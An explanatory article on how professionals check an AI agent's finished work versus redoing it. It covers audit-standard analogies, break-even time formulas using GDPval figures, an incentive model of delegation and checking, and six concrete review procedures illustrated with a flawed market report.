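# Checking an AI Agent's Work Versus Redoing It: Human Review in Professional Workflows

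## What is the difference between checking an AI agent's work and redoing it?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, web search or code, and returns a finished product. The product may be a report, a contract review, a data analysis or a piece of software. The reviewer is the person who checks it and then accepts, corrects or rejects it. To decide how far to trust the work, the reviewer can examine it and judge whether it is good enough, redo all of it and compare the results, or do something in between.

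Reviewing an AI agent's work is a new job for many professionals. *Humans in the Loop* (2026), an MIT study of more than twenty companies in fields from healthcare to manufacturing, found that workers with generative AI tools increasingly oversee a process instead of carrying it out. Airline pilots and utility operators have long worked that way, but lawyers and doctors mostly have not. Testing whether human review improves on what the agent would have delivered alone is harder than it looks, partly because "checking" covers several quite different activities.

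Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances gives an agent three years of sales files and asks for a market report: a spreadsheet of sales by region and product, a short summary with citations, and a recommendation on where to expand next. The agent returns all three, but the report has two errors. The summary cites a trade association for market growth of 6%, while the figure on the association's page is 4%. The agent also left several hundred sales records out of the spreadsheet because they had no region filled in. Most of them came from one distributor in the north, so the north looks weak and the agent recommends expanding in the south. Someone who read only the report would notice neither error, but the wrong growth figure is much easier to find than the missing records.

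### From a glance to a full repeat

Validation means examining a finished piece of work to judge whether it is fit for use, without producing it again. Replication means producing the work again from the same inputs, without seeing the first result, and comparing the two. Medicine and drug trials use replication for some of their most consequential work. Partial redoing means repeating only chosen steps or figures. These methods overlap in practice, so this table arranges them on a scale. Effort usually rises from top to bottom, though some work takes nearly as long to check as to do.

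| What the reviewer does | In the market report | What it can bring to light |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the output | Opens the files and looks at the charts | Missing parts, absurd results |
| Reads closely | Compares the summary with the spreadsheet and with what she knows of the market | Contradictions, implausible figures |
| Compares with sources | Opens the trade association's page | The wrong growth figure |
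| Reads the trace, the record of the agent's steps, sources and tool calls | Looks for steps that removed or changed data | The dropped records, if she finds the right line |
| Redoes a part | Adds up northern sales from the raw files | The dropped records, if she picks the north |
| Replicates the whole | Has a colleague write the report from the files alone | Any choice or omission on which the two versions differ |

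The first four rows are all validation. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), which examined how people review an agent's completed task, uses its own terms for part of this range. An output check looks only at the final product, a workflow check looks at the steps behind it, and a cross-check compares information from different places. A cross-check can be either validation or redoing as defined here, since it includes both comparing the output with the original request and rerunning a single step to see whether the result is the same.

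Validation is good at finding what looks wrong or contradicts a source, but weak when the work is coherent, correctly computed and built on a choice the reviewer never sees. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give almost the same example as the market report, in which an agent drops incomplete records and so changes the population that an analysis describes. They also constructed 500 software cases of this problem. They took projects with detailed written requirements and runnable tests, and altered one documented behaviour at a time, for instance by replacing a score that required an exact match with one that accepted a similar meaning. They kept an alteration only if the project's existing tests still passed and a new test, written to detect the change, failed, so a reviewer who relied on the existing tests would have missed all 500. Because Sun and colleagues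 planted the changes, the exercise shows that such faults can exist but does not measure how often agents produce them unprompted.

A reviewer can also miss omissions if she checks only what the agent included. The FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit evidence, addresses this problem in terms of the direction of testing. If an auditor suspects that a company has understated its debts to suppliers, testing the debts in its books gives her no relevant evidence, because the missing ones are not there. She has to start from unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements or later payments. Similarly, a reviewer could trace every figure in the agent's spreadsheet back to the sales files, find each one correct, and still miss a sales record the agent left out. She would find the omission quickly by checking whether each sales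 record had reached the spreadsheet.

A reviewer can therefore sometimes find an omission without redoing all the work, but only by thinking to run a check that starts from the inputs. The advantage of redoing the work is that nobody has to suspect a problem beforehand. A colleague who writes the report from scratch will come across the records without a region, will have to deal with them, and may well handle them differently from the agent.

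Trained people make different choices even when they work carefully. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes three studies in which separate human teams analysed the same data. Twenty-nine teams with one soccer dataset disagreed on the size and statistical significance of an effect, and 73 teams testing one social-policy hypothesis disagreed on whether the effect was positive or negative. Among 164 finance teams, the spread between teams was comparable to the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Agents also differ. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents instructed to hold opposing prior beliefs reported different and often opposing conclusions from the same data and question, in subjects from political science to biology. Most important for a reviewer, the choices behind such differences are rarely visible in the published result, according to *Many AI Analysts,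 One Dataset* (2026).

This limits replication too. When two versions of the market report disagree, the company knows that they reflect different choices, but not yet which version is wrong, if either is. Even when they agree, both may rely on the same faulty sales file.

### How auditors draw the line

Auditing separated these activities long before AI agents existed. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of public companies in the United States, defines three of them in *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence. Inspection is examining information or physically examining an asset. Recalculation is checking mathematical accuracy. Reperformance is independently carrying out procedures or controls that the company's own staff originally performed. The British standard has nearly the same definitions. Both standards also rank evidence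 that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly, and neither allows the auditor to rely on inquiry (asking the people concerned) alone. Asking an agent whether it is sure of its figures resembles inquiry, so an auditor would treat the answer as weak evidence.

Some of these audit terms match the review of agents' work only loosely. Inspection is close to validation, and recalculation is a form of partial redoing. Reperformance applies to particular procedures and controls, and its definition does not require that the auditor be unaware of the first result. The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, which covers accounting estimates such as the likely loss on unpaid loans, includes a procedure closer to replication, in which the auditor develops an independent expectation and compares it with the company's estimate. The standard also lets the auditor test the process the company used, look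 at what happened afterwards, or combine these approaches.

The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* (2025) explains that auditors find estimates difficult because they may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to whatever confirms it. This is the reason for an independent check, in which the reviewer forms a view or reaches a result before seeing the one under review. *Audit Focus* also lists common failings found in inspections of firms that audit smaller companies, including testing an estimate's significant assumptions only by asking about them or redoing the arithmetic. In the market report, a reviewer who recalculates the north's share of sales from the agent's own spreadsheet will get the same answer as the agent, because the error isn't in the arithmetic.

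Auditors also follow strict rules about samples. Under AS 1105, an auditor may test every item, pick specific items that look risky or large, or draw an audit sample to evaluate the whole class, but may not project results from the hand-picked items to the rest. Reviewers who redo only part of an agent's work should take the same care. Recomputing the five strangest figures in a spreadsheet is a sensible use of an hour, but finding all five correct is little evidence about the other two hundred.

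The IAASB (2026), the board that writes the international auditing standards, published draft revisions to the text on 5 August 2026 and is taking comments until 15 December, so the existing text still applies. According to the Australian board's summary, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), information becomes audit evidence under the drafts only after an auditor has applied a procedure to it. An agent's report that nobody has examined is much like information to which no auditor has yet applied a procedure.

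### Four ways a review can end

A reviewer checking a figure in the market report can leave a correct figure alone, fix a wrong one, accept a wrong one (a missed error), or change a correct one for the worse (a harmful correction). A single review of the whole report can produce all four outcomes.

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as fix them, and both affect whether a review improves the work, though discussions of human oversight tend to focus on the errors caught. Suppose an agent's report contains 200 figures and statements, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who finds half of the errors, a detection rate of 50%, fixes 5 but also changes 3 correct items to wrong ones, leaving 8 errors. If a better agent produces a report with only 4 errors, and she again finds half and introduces 3, the report ends up with 5 errors, one more than before her review.

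Let p be the share of items that are wrong, d the share of those errors the reviewer detects, and h the share of correct items she makes wrong. If she fixes every error she detects, the share of wrong items after the review is p(1 − d) + (1 − p)h, so the review helps only if pd is greater than (1 − p)h. As agents improve, p falls, and a reviewer whose habits stay the same can start to do more harm than good without noticing. The formula counts all errors equally, but the missing northern sales matter more than a dozen rounding errors.

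A study of human review should compare the reviewed work with the output of the AI alone, and preferably also with that of a human alone. Counting the errors reviewers caught or the work they accepted is not enough. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), two evaluation staff at a research hub separately reviewed 507 findings that an agent had gathered about ten scholars. They could accept, edit or reject each finding and add any that the agent had missed. The main measure was the share of findings that both reviewers accepted or edited. This reasonably measures whether the staff could use the agent's draft, but an error that both reviewers missed would count as a success.

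Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether an agent's work is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people doing programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that did not show. When participants missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants, but some of these participants did check the output and missed the defects because their checks were too generic.

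### How common human checking is

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed the teams behind 20 systems between April and November 2025. Their main results use the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. Of these, 74% reported human evaluation, in which experts, operators or end users judge whether outputs are correct, and 52% reported using an AI model as a judge.

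The 74% represents 23 of the 31 respondents who answered this question, which, like every question in the survey, was optional. Respondents could select several methods, so the figure is good evidence that human checking is common among them but weaker evidence for the abstract's claim that they depend on it "primarily". The answers also cover testing during development, not only the review of finished work. Pan and colleagues recruited through an agent conference at Berkeley, an industry meetup, an online course and professional networks, and their interviewees were mostly in the Americas. Most importantly, they asked the engineers who build agents, and the nurses and sales staff who use some of these systems might describe the checking differently. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

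The interviews describe the checking in more detail. Some teams have an AI judge score its confidence in each output, then send experts the doubtful outputs and a random sample of the confident ones. On other teams, the agent proposes a repair to a computer system and an engineer carries it out. This is mostly validation of short stretches of work, since 68% of the deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Sun and colleagues consider much longer runs, in which the agent can do more than a user is able to follow.

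People may also check an agent's work less carefully as they get used to it. The Decoder reported on Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. New users approved all of the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it even more freedom. They may still have read the code afterwards. Little research could settle the question, because most work on oversight is either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026).

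### What a review is for

Organisations ask for human review for several reasons at once, and a check that serves one of them can fail another. One reason is quality, since the manager wants the market report to be right. Another is safety. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise agents while they run, because agents' actions sometimes have serious or irreversible consequences and a review of outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors. If an agent emails a flawed report to every distributor, a thorough review the next morning may improve the next edition but comes too late for this one. A rule that a person must approve each outgoing message would have prevented the damage, even if that person never opened the spreadsheet.

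Accountability is a separate matter. Sun and colleagues observe that users remain responsible for work they have given to an agent. A signature on the report shows who is responsible, but not whether that person compared anything with the sales files. Redoing the work can also teach the person who does it. A junior analyst who rebuilds the report from the raw files may learn that one northern distributor never fills in the region. That knowledge is useful to the company even if her version is no better than the agent's and is never used.

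## When does checking cost less than redoing?

Checking a quotation against its source takes about a minute, however long the agent spent finding it. Making sure that a literature search missed nothing can take as long as the search itself. How much time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check compared with redoing it, and on how often the reviewer can accept the work.

### Why some work is cheap to check

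Checking takes little work when the reviewer has something definite to compare the work with. A reviewer can check a quotation against its source, a total against the figures above it, and sometimes a program against tests that run in seconds. The difference in effort between producing work and checking it is probably greatest in mathematics. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) describes a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before some pattern is bound to appear in it. An internal version of the model found the proof, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, later confirmed it. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the question the mathematicians had in mind, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

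Tests do something similar for code, but only for the behaviour they cover, as Sun and colleagues showed with 500 altered programs. When the tests cover too little, writing better ones can be a large part of the work of checking.

Checking for omissions takes a lot of work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a vendor's benchmark of tax work, includes a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that the client would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed. A reviewer could confirm everything in the answer and still miss this. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to know the rule (the owner must have lived there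 for two of the five years before the sale) and work out the date, which is a good part of the job.

A reviewer cannot compare a forecast with the outcome, because the outcome is not yet known. She can check the inputs and the arithmetic and judge whether the assumptions are reasonable, but the care taken over a forecast does not determine whether it turns out right. To check it further, she has to make her own forecast, as auditors do when they develop an independent expectation of an estimate.

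Most work products have some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. In the kitchen-appliance maker's market report, the growth figure takes a minute to check, confirming that the sales records are complete takes longer, and the advice to expand in the south rests partly on a guess about future demand.

### The expected time of trying the agent first

Suppose a professional lets the agent try, reviews the draft, and does the work herself if the draft is not good enough. Let H be the time she needs to do the work, R the time she needs to review a draft, and w the chance that the draft is acceptable. She spends R in every case. With probability 1 − w she also spends H. Her expected time is therefore

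R + (1 − w)H

This leaves out the agent's running time, during which she can do something else. Trying the agent saves time on average when the sum is less than H, that is, when w is greater than R/H.

If the market report would take her 7 hours to write and 1.5 hours to review, the agent's break-even success rate is 1.5/7, or 21%. With an agent that succeeds half the time, she can expect to spend 1.5 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 hours, a saving of 2 hours. But 5 hours is an average. Half the reports take 1.5 hours and the other half take 8.5, which could be a problem if the report is due at the end of the day.

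The ratio of review time to working time, R/H, varies between kinds of work. If a job takes 7 hours to do and 5 to review properly, the agent has to succeed on more than 71% of attempts to save time. If a proper review takes as long as the work, even a perfect agent saves no time.

The reviewer can usually keep some of a rejected draft, such as the charts or the list of sources, but the calculation so far has treated it as worthless. If she has to redo a share k of the work, the expected time becomes R + (1 − w)kH. The table shows the 7-hour report when none of a rejected draft is reusable and when half of it is.

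| Chance that the draft is acceptable | Expected hours, nothing reusable | Expected hours, half reusable |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| 21% | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Reusing parts of rejected drafts matters most when the agent is bad. Once the reviewer can salvage more than about 21% of a rejected draft, trying the agent saves time on average even if she never accepts a draft whole. But she has to find out which parts are sound, which takes longer than simply accepting or rejecting the draft. She also loses the main advantage of redoing the work, because a report rebuilt on the agent's spreadsheet will still lack the northern sales records.

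### GDPval's numbers

OpenAI applied this formula to real measurements in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on work produced by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For an open set of 220 tasks, other experts ranked unlabelled deliverables from a model and a human expert. The experts who wrote the tasks reported that the work took 404 minutes on average, and reviewers from the same occupation validated the times. Monitoring software recorded that graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they assessed a task. Break-even in time is therefore 109/404, or about 27%. The work cost $361 on average and the review $86, so break-even in money is about 24%.

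The appendix compares three ways of counting. The naive ratio divides the human's time by the model's and ignores review altogether. "Try once" is the formula above plus the model's running time. In the last version the expert keeps asking for new drafts and reviewing each one before she gives up and does the work herself. With n attempts, the expected time is

(M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ)/w + (1 − w)ⁿH

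where M is the model's running time. As n grows, this approaches (M + R)/w, and the published figures match that limit, in which the expert never gives up.

| Model | Win rate | Naive speed-up | Try once | Keep trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

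GPT-5 produced a deliverable in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times faster than a person. But an expert who reviews each deliverable, and redoes the work in the 61% of cases where GPT-5 did not win, spends about 360 minutes per task on average instead of 404, saving only 44 minutes. With GPT-4o she would lose time, and she would lose more with every further attempt.

The "keep trying" column looks optimistic because its formula treats every new draft as an independent attempt with the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of the tasks and never on the others, more attempts would not help. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula also errs in the other direction, because the professional would improve her instructions after each failure and review faster as she got to know the task.

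Using averages in the formula overstates the time saved when the agent fails more often on longer tasks. GDPval's win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Suppose one task takes 2 hours and has an 80% chance of success, and another takes 12 hours and has a 20% chance. The averages are 7 hours and 50%, so with a 1.5-hour review the formula gives 5 hours per task. Calculating each task separately gives an average of 6.5 hours, which reduces the saving from 2 hours per task to half an hour.

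### What the formula assumes about the reviewer

The formula assumes that the reviewer never misjudges whether a draft is acceptable, but GDPval's own graders agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons.

Missed errors make the reviewer look faster. In the 7-hour example with an agent that succeeds half the time, a reviewer who misses half of the bad drafts spends 3.25 hours on average instead of 5, but she delivers a bad report one time in four. Each bad draft she misses saves her the 7 hours of redoing it, which is worthwhile only if a bad report does less damage than 7 hours of her time is worth. A timesheet would show the hours saved but not the bad reports. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

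The review time is also only a proxy for how long an ordinary reviewer would take. GDPval's graders ranked deliverables that included an expert's version, which an ordinary reviewer does not have, and they were not accountable for errors they missed. Both differences may have made them faster. But they were new to the task, which may have made them slower than a reviewer who wrote the request. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

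The definition of w is another problem, and it probably makes the analysis too harsh on the model. A "win" means the expert preferred the model's work to a colleague's, which is a higher bar than being fit for use. When other experts graded a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". If only drafts in those two categories needed redoing, at most about 18% of all tasks would be redone, and the expected time would fall from 360 minutes to about 185. The choice of standard affects the result more than the choice between o3 and GPT-5.

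GDPval leaves out time on both sides of the comparison. It does not count the time spent reviewing a human's deliverable, although most firms do review it, and it assumes that the human's work is always good enough. It also does not count the time needed to write instructions for the AI. The tasks came with full context, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average. A manager who spends an hour explaining what she wants should add that hour to R.

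### Current scores

Models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, GPT-5.4 83.0%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 80.3%. These scores include ties, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 39.0%, which counts only wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, lists the win rate and the rate of wins plus ties as separate measures.

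If a tie counts as acceptable and a review still takes 109 minutes, a score of 84.9% reduces the expected time to about 170 minutes, which is 2.4 times faster than working alone. Review accounts for nearly two thirds of that time. Even a perfect model's work would need the 109-minute review, so the speed-up could not exceed 3.7 times.

Since April, the scores have mostly compared models with each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports ratings of 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,494 for GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, a version of the benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, and on the usual Elo scale that gap means the higher-rated model wins about four comparisons in five. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the next generation, lists no GDPval score. In November, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus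 5.5 first by a narrow margin. The value of w is probably higher now than GPT-5.5's score suggests, but it can't be calculated from a ranking of models because the comparison includes no human work.

### Why a sensible person skips the check

The professional in GDPval always reviews the AI's work, but real professionals often don't, and not necessarily because they are lazy or trust the AI too much. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who knows exactly how good she and the AI are, yet rationally checks less than her employer would want.

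The worker decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task from scratch. Let a be the AI's chance of getting the task right, b the worker's own chance, and d her detection rate. A delegated task can end well in two ways: the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong, she notices, and her own attempt succeeds. The chance of success is

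a + (1 − a) × d × b

In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, so delegating without checking succeeds 65% of the time. If the worker checks the AI's output and detects a share d of its errors, the success rate is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.75 × d, which reaches 75% when d is about 38%. At that detection rate, the AI gets 35 of 100 tasks wrong, and she catches about 13 of those and gets 10 of the 13 right. If she detects a smaller share, the employer would get more correct work by having her do the tasks herself. If she caught every error, 91% of tasks would be correct, more than either could achieve alone. The model assumes she never makes a correct answer wrong, which favors checking.

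Detecting errors takes effort, and Huang and colleagues assume that this effort has diminishing returns. A worker finds the obvious errors on the first look. To find the rest, she has to recompute results, consult outside sources or call a specialist. In one of their formulas, the detection rate is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the checking effort and α is the worker's skill at checking. Under this formula, if the first half hour catches half of the errors, the second catches half of what is left, and so on. The worker stops when the effort of another half hour outweighs the value to her of catching the errors she expects to find in it.

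Success on a task is usually worth less to the worker than to her employer. In the example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to the employer. Handing the task over unchecked lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, so she loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units. If doing the task herself would take more than 1.4 units of effort, she is better off delegating without checking. The employer loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 units. It bears only 30% of the burden of her effort, so it gains back 0.3 units for each unit of effort she saves. The task never takes more than 5 units of effort in this example, so the employer gains back at most 1.5 units and always loses overall.

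The worker's behaviour can also change suddenly. Each task she delegates adds the same benefit or loss, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny change in skill can make her switch. For example, a worker who needs 1.25 units of effort to do the task does it herself while she is poor at checking, and gets 75% right. Once her checking improves just past the point where delegating with a light check suits her equally well, she delegates everything. With the example's other settings, she then catches only about 22% of the AI's errors, so a slight improvement in her checking lowers her success rate from 75% to about 71%.

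The move from checked to unchecked delegation is less abrupt in the basic model, because the best amount of checking effort shrinks smoothly to zero as skill at checking falls. Huang and colleagues find that this decline can be less smooth when they relax their assumptions about costs and returns. A fixed setup time, such as an hour to get access to the raw sales files, would plausibly have that effect because it rules out a five-minute check.

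A better AI can make the result worse in the same way. When the AI succeeds 65% of the time, a worker who is very bad at checking, and for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort, does it herself and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, she loses only 0.7 units by delegating without checking, which is less than the effort she saves. She therefore delegates, and the success rate the employer gets falls from 75% to 70%.

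Several of the paper's extensions make things worse. A worker who overestimates the AI delegates even more, and a tight deadline can leave her without enough time either to check carefully or to do the work by hand. Letting her reuse part of a rejected draft means that delegating and checking takes less effort, but it barely changes the overall pattern.

Huang and colleagues also show how the model could be applied to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI's output. A reading counted as correct only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone was correct on 17 cases (44.7%), the AI alone on 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI's help on 15 (39.5%). With the AI's help, her average time per case fell by about a third. In the model's terms, she caught about 9% of the AI's errors but needed to catch about 28% to match her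 unaided accuracy. These results differ by only one to three cases, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not as a test of the model.

### Paying people to check

An employer might try to pay reviewers to check more carefully, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves if the employer can see only whether the final product was right.

Suppose a thorough check fixes every error but takes effort that the reviewer values at $50, and the employer pays her a bonus for each correct report. When 35% of drafts are wrong, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 35 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $143 to justify the effort. When 5% are wrong, it has to be at least $1,000, because a reviewer who never opened the file would still collect it 95% of the time. The employer then pays $1,000 for every correct report to obtain $50 of effort. The employer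 could cut her basic pay to compensate, but then one missed error would cost her most of her income for the job.

Paying $1,000 for each error found would be cheaper, about $50 per report on average, but it would also reward her for reporting errors that don't exist. The remaining option is to reward the checking itself, where the employer can observe it. In Huang and colleagues' model, this reward leads more workers to check what they delegate and reduces the range of cases in which AI lowers quality, though the effect depends on the worker's ability.

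### Cheap drafts and expensive reviewers

These incentives matter more if drafts keep getting cheaper and expert time does not. The amount of reliable work a firm could deliver would then depend on how much its people could check. GDPval's figures suggest that this was already true in 2025 for the tasks it covers. A GPT-5 deliverable cost less than a dollar to produce and $86 to review, so halving the price of the model would have saved about 40 cents.

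The growing volume of AI work adds to the pressure on reviewers. Requests from businesses to large reasoning models tripled within seven months, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026). Many requests never lead to finished work that someone has to review. Still, a reviewer with 35 hours a week who needs 1.5 hours per report can review 23 reports a week. If the agents deliver 70, she can review a third of them properly, spend half an hour on each, or ask for two more reviewers. A firm that quietly chooses the half-hour reviews keeps the time it saves, while its clients may suffer much of the harm from the errors.

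Checking may well take less time in future than this argument requires, because people get faster with practice and AI tools can take over some of the checks. Firms also don't need to check everything. As w rises, a random sample may be enough for routine work, and an internal memo may need no review. Some of the reviewing isn't new either, because managers already read what their staff write. If a manager would have spent an hour reviewing a colleague's version of the 7-hour report, the fair comparison is with 8 hours, which lowers the break-even point from 21% to 19%.

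I find the argument most convincing for work like the condo sale, where the reviewer must reconstruct much of the job to know nothing is missing. It is weak for mathematics that a computer can check, where checking is getting easier too.

### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Companies' accounts of time saved tend to leave out the time spent on review. OpenAI reports that its finance team used its coding agent, Codex, to review 24,771 tax forms totaling 71,637 pages, and finished two weeks earlier than the year before. It also reports that an employee who automated weekly business reports saves 5 to 10 hours a week. OpenAI, which sells the product, published both examples in a launch announcement and did not include how long staff spent checking or how many errors they found.

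For the tax forms, checking time could determine whether review takes less time than redoing the work. One minute of human checking per form would come to 413 hours, or more than ten working weeks for one person. The team may have spread this over many people, checked a sample, or relied on automatic comparisons, and each would give a different R and detection rate. In another example from the same announcement, OpenAI's communications staff built a scoring system for speaking requests so that an agent could handle the low-risk ones automatically and send the others to a person. This reduces review time because nobody checks the requests scored as low-risk, but the saving is real only if the scoring correctly identifies the risky ones.

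## How do professionals check and correct agent output?

Two reviewers who each spend 90 minutes on the same report can find different errors, because each way of checking catches some errors and misses others. The appliance maker's market report already has a wrong growth figure and a spreadsheet that is missing several hundred records. Suppose it has four more errors, so that there is one for each of six common checking procedures to catch.

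### Six procedures and six errors

The first step is to read the report. Its summary calls the stand mixer the company's weakest product, but its recommendation puts the stand mixer at the centre of the southern launch, a contradiction that an attentive reader will notice. Reading also reveals missing sections, absurd figures and answers to questions the manager didn't ask.

Even a careful reviewer is unlikely to find an error that leaves the text coherent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals at a large technology company evaluated, without AI, a flawed data analysis about the use of a software tool. The analysis left out people who had not adopted the tool, as the text openly stated, and 70% of the participants objected to this. None of them noticed an error that required comparing the text with the numbers. The text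 explained what a negative correlation would mean, but the correlations next to it were practically zero.

The second error is visible only in the trace. One southern distributor pays in euros, and the agent's request for current exchange rates failed, so it converted the payments at a rate two years out of date. Reviewers can also use the trace to find other failed steps, substituted values and files that the agent never opened. But the trace doesn't show whether a step was sensible. The step that removed the records without a region appears there too, and it looks like ordinary data cleaning. Since a long trace can take hours to read in full, a reviewer will usually do better to search it for failures and deletions.

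A reviewer who traces claims to their sources will catch the wrong growth figure. While on the trade association's page, she should also check that its 4% covers the same country, years and products as the report, because an agent can copy a number correctly and still misapply it. She won't learn from this whether the association's figure is reliable or whether the agent passed over a better source. If a claim has no citation, she has to find a source herself.

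By recalculating, a reviewer finds an error in the growth of southern sales, which rose from $4 million to $5 million. The report gives the growth as 20% because the agent divided the increase by the later year's sales. Dividing by the earlier year's sales gives 25%. This check takes seconds and matters most for the few figures on which the recommendation depends. Here, though, the correction makes the south look even more attractive in a report that already favoured it too much because of the missing northern records.

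Reviewers can check an agent's work against known cases, which are items for which they already have the right answer. For example, a reviewer may know that one retailer bought 3,000 kettles last year and returned 900, leaving 2,100, but the agent's spreadsheet shows 3,900. The agent added returns to sales instead of subtracting them, and did so for every retailer, so checking one figure exposes an error that affects hundreds of rows. Checking a retailer that returned nothing would have missed the error. The most useful known cases are therefore awkward ones, such as a cancelled order or a product that changed its name.

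The reviewer looks for omissions by comparing the output with the inputs. She counts 48,200 records in the sales files, but the spreadsheet accounts for only 47,640. She lists the missing 560 and sees that most come from one northern distributor. She can also check the output against each item in the manager's request. Both checks need a list to compare against. If a competitor is about to open a factory in the south and neither the files nor the request mentions it, only someone who knows the market will notice the omission.

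This sequence runs roughly from the most to the least obvious check, which is a poor order to work in. The missing records change the northern totals and perhaps the recommendation, so a reviewer who starts by polishing the summary may have to do it twice. If she has only an hour, it makes more sense to check completeness and the known cases first, then the key calculations, and to read the prose once the numbers are final.

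### How analysts check an AI's analysis

Analysts checking an AI's work tend to start with its explanation and investigate further when something seems odd. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) described this pattern in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, before agents could carry out long tasks. They asked 22 people who analysed data at a large software company to check answers from Code Interpreter, an OpenAI assistant that writes and runs analysis code. The participants could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data and the intermediate tables, but they could not ask the AI questions.

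Most of the answers contained a mistake the assistant had actually made. Asked how many items bought in November had been returned, it counted units instead of distinct products. When listing the five top-rated Nivea products, it ignored everything sold as "Nivea Men". In another task, it calculated percentages that added up to 100 across the wrong categories.

The analysts often began with the procedure, trying to work out what the AI had done, and turned to the data once they had noticed a problem. This is an efficient way to pin down a suspected error, but it is less suited to the Nivea list, where the explanation can sound right and the missing products are visible only in the data. The participants were probably more alert than they would be at work, because the tutorial had shown them an AI mistake and the researchers had warned them to expect others.

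Ma and colleagues' main task shows that review can fail badly when the output looks finished and time is short. The same 20 professionals, a mix of designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists, had 30 minutes to use an agent to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the agent had to invent a stand-in, and by default it built this from the same variables it then used to make predictions. This is like defining likely leavers as people who attend few meetings, then finding that people who attend few meetings are likely to leave. Such a model can be over 90% accurate and still be no help in predicting who will leave. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 handed in one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

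Nine participants reviewed the agent's work only superficially. Four others, all with strong data-science skills, criticised its choices and redirected it. Their notebooks scored somewhat higher for validity (62% against 52% on the researchers' scale) but far lower for completeness (16% against 79%). With so few people, the difference in validity could easily be due to chance, and Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses to test. The difference in completeness is large enough to suggest that half an hour was too short to supervise the agent closely and still finish.

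Two participants left much of the checking to the agent. One had agents criticise each other's work. The other asked the agent whether the prototype included everything in the brief, a test that a worthless notebook could pass. Both participants delivered complete notebooks but missed the circular model.

### How success varied with the method of checking

*From Review to Reuse* provides more direct evidence on which checks are associated with finding an agent's error. Its 20 participants, aged 18 to 32, used AI agents at least weekly, and seven had recently built or edited automated workflows. After a tutorial, each completed two or three sessions, 46 in total. In each session, the participant watched a replay of an agent doing an office task and then judged whether it had completed the task correctly. Everyone given the same task saw the same run, with the same error.

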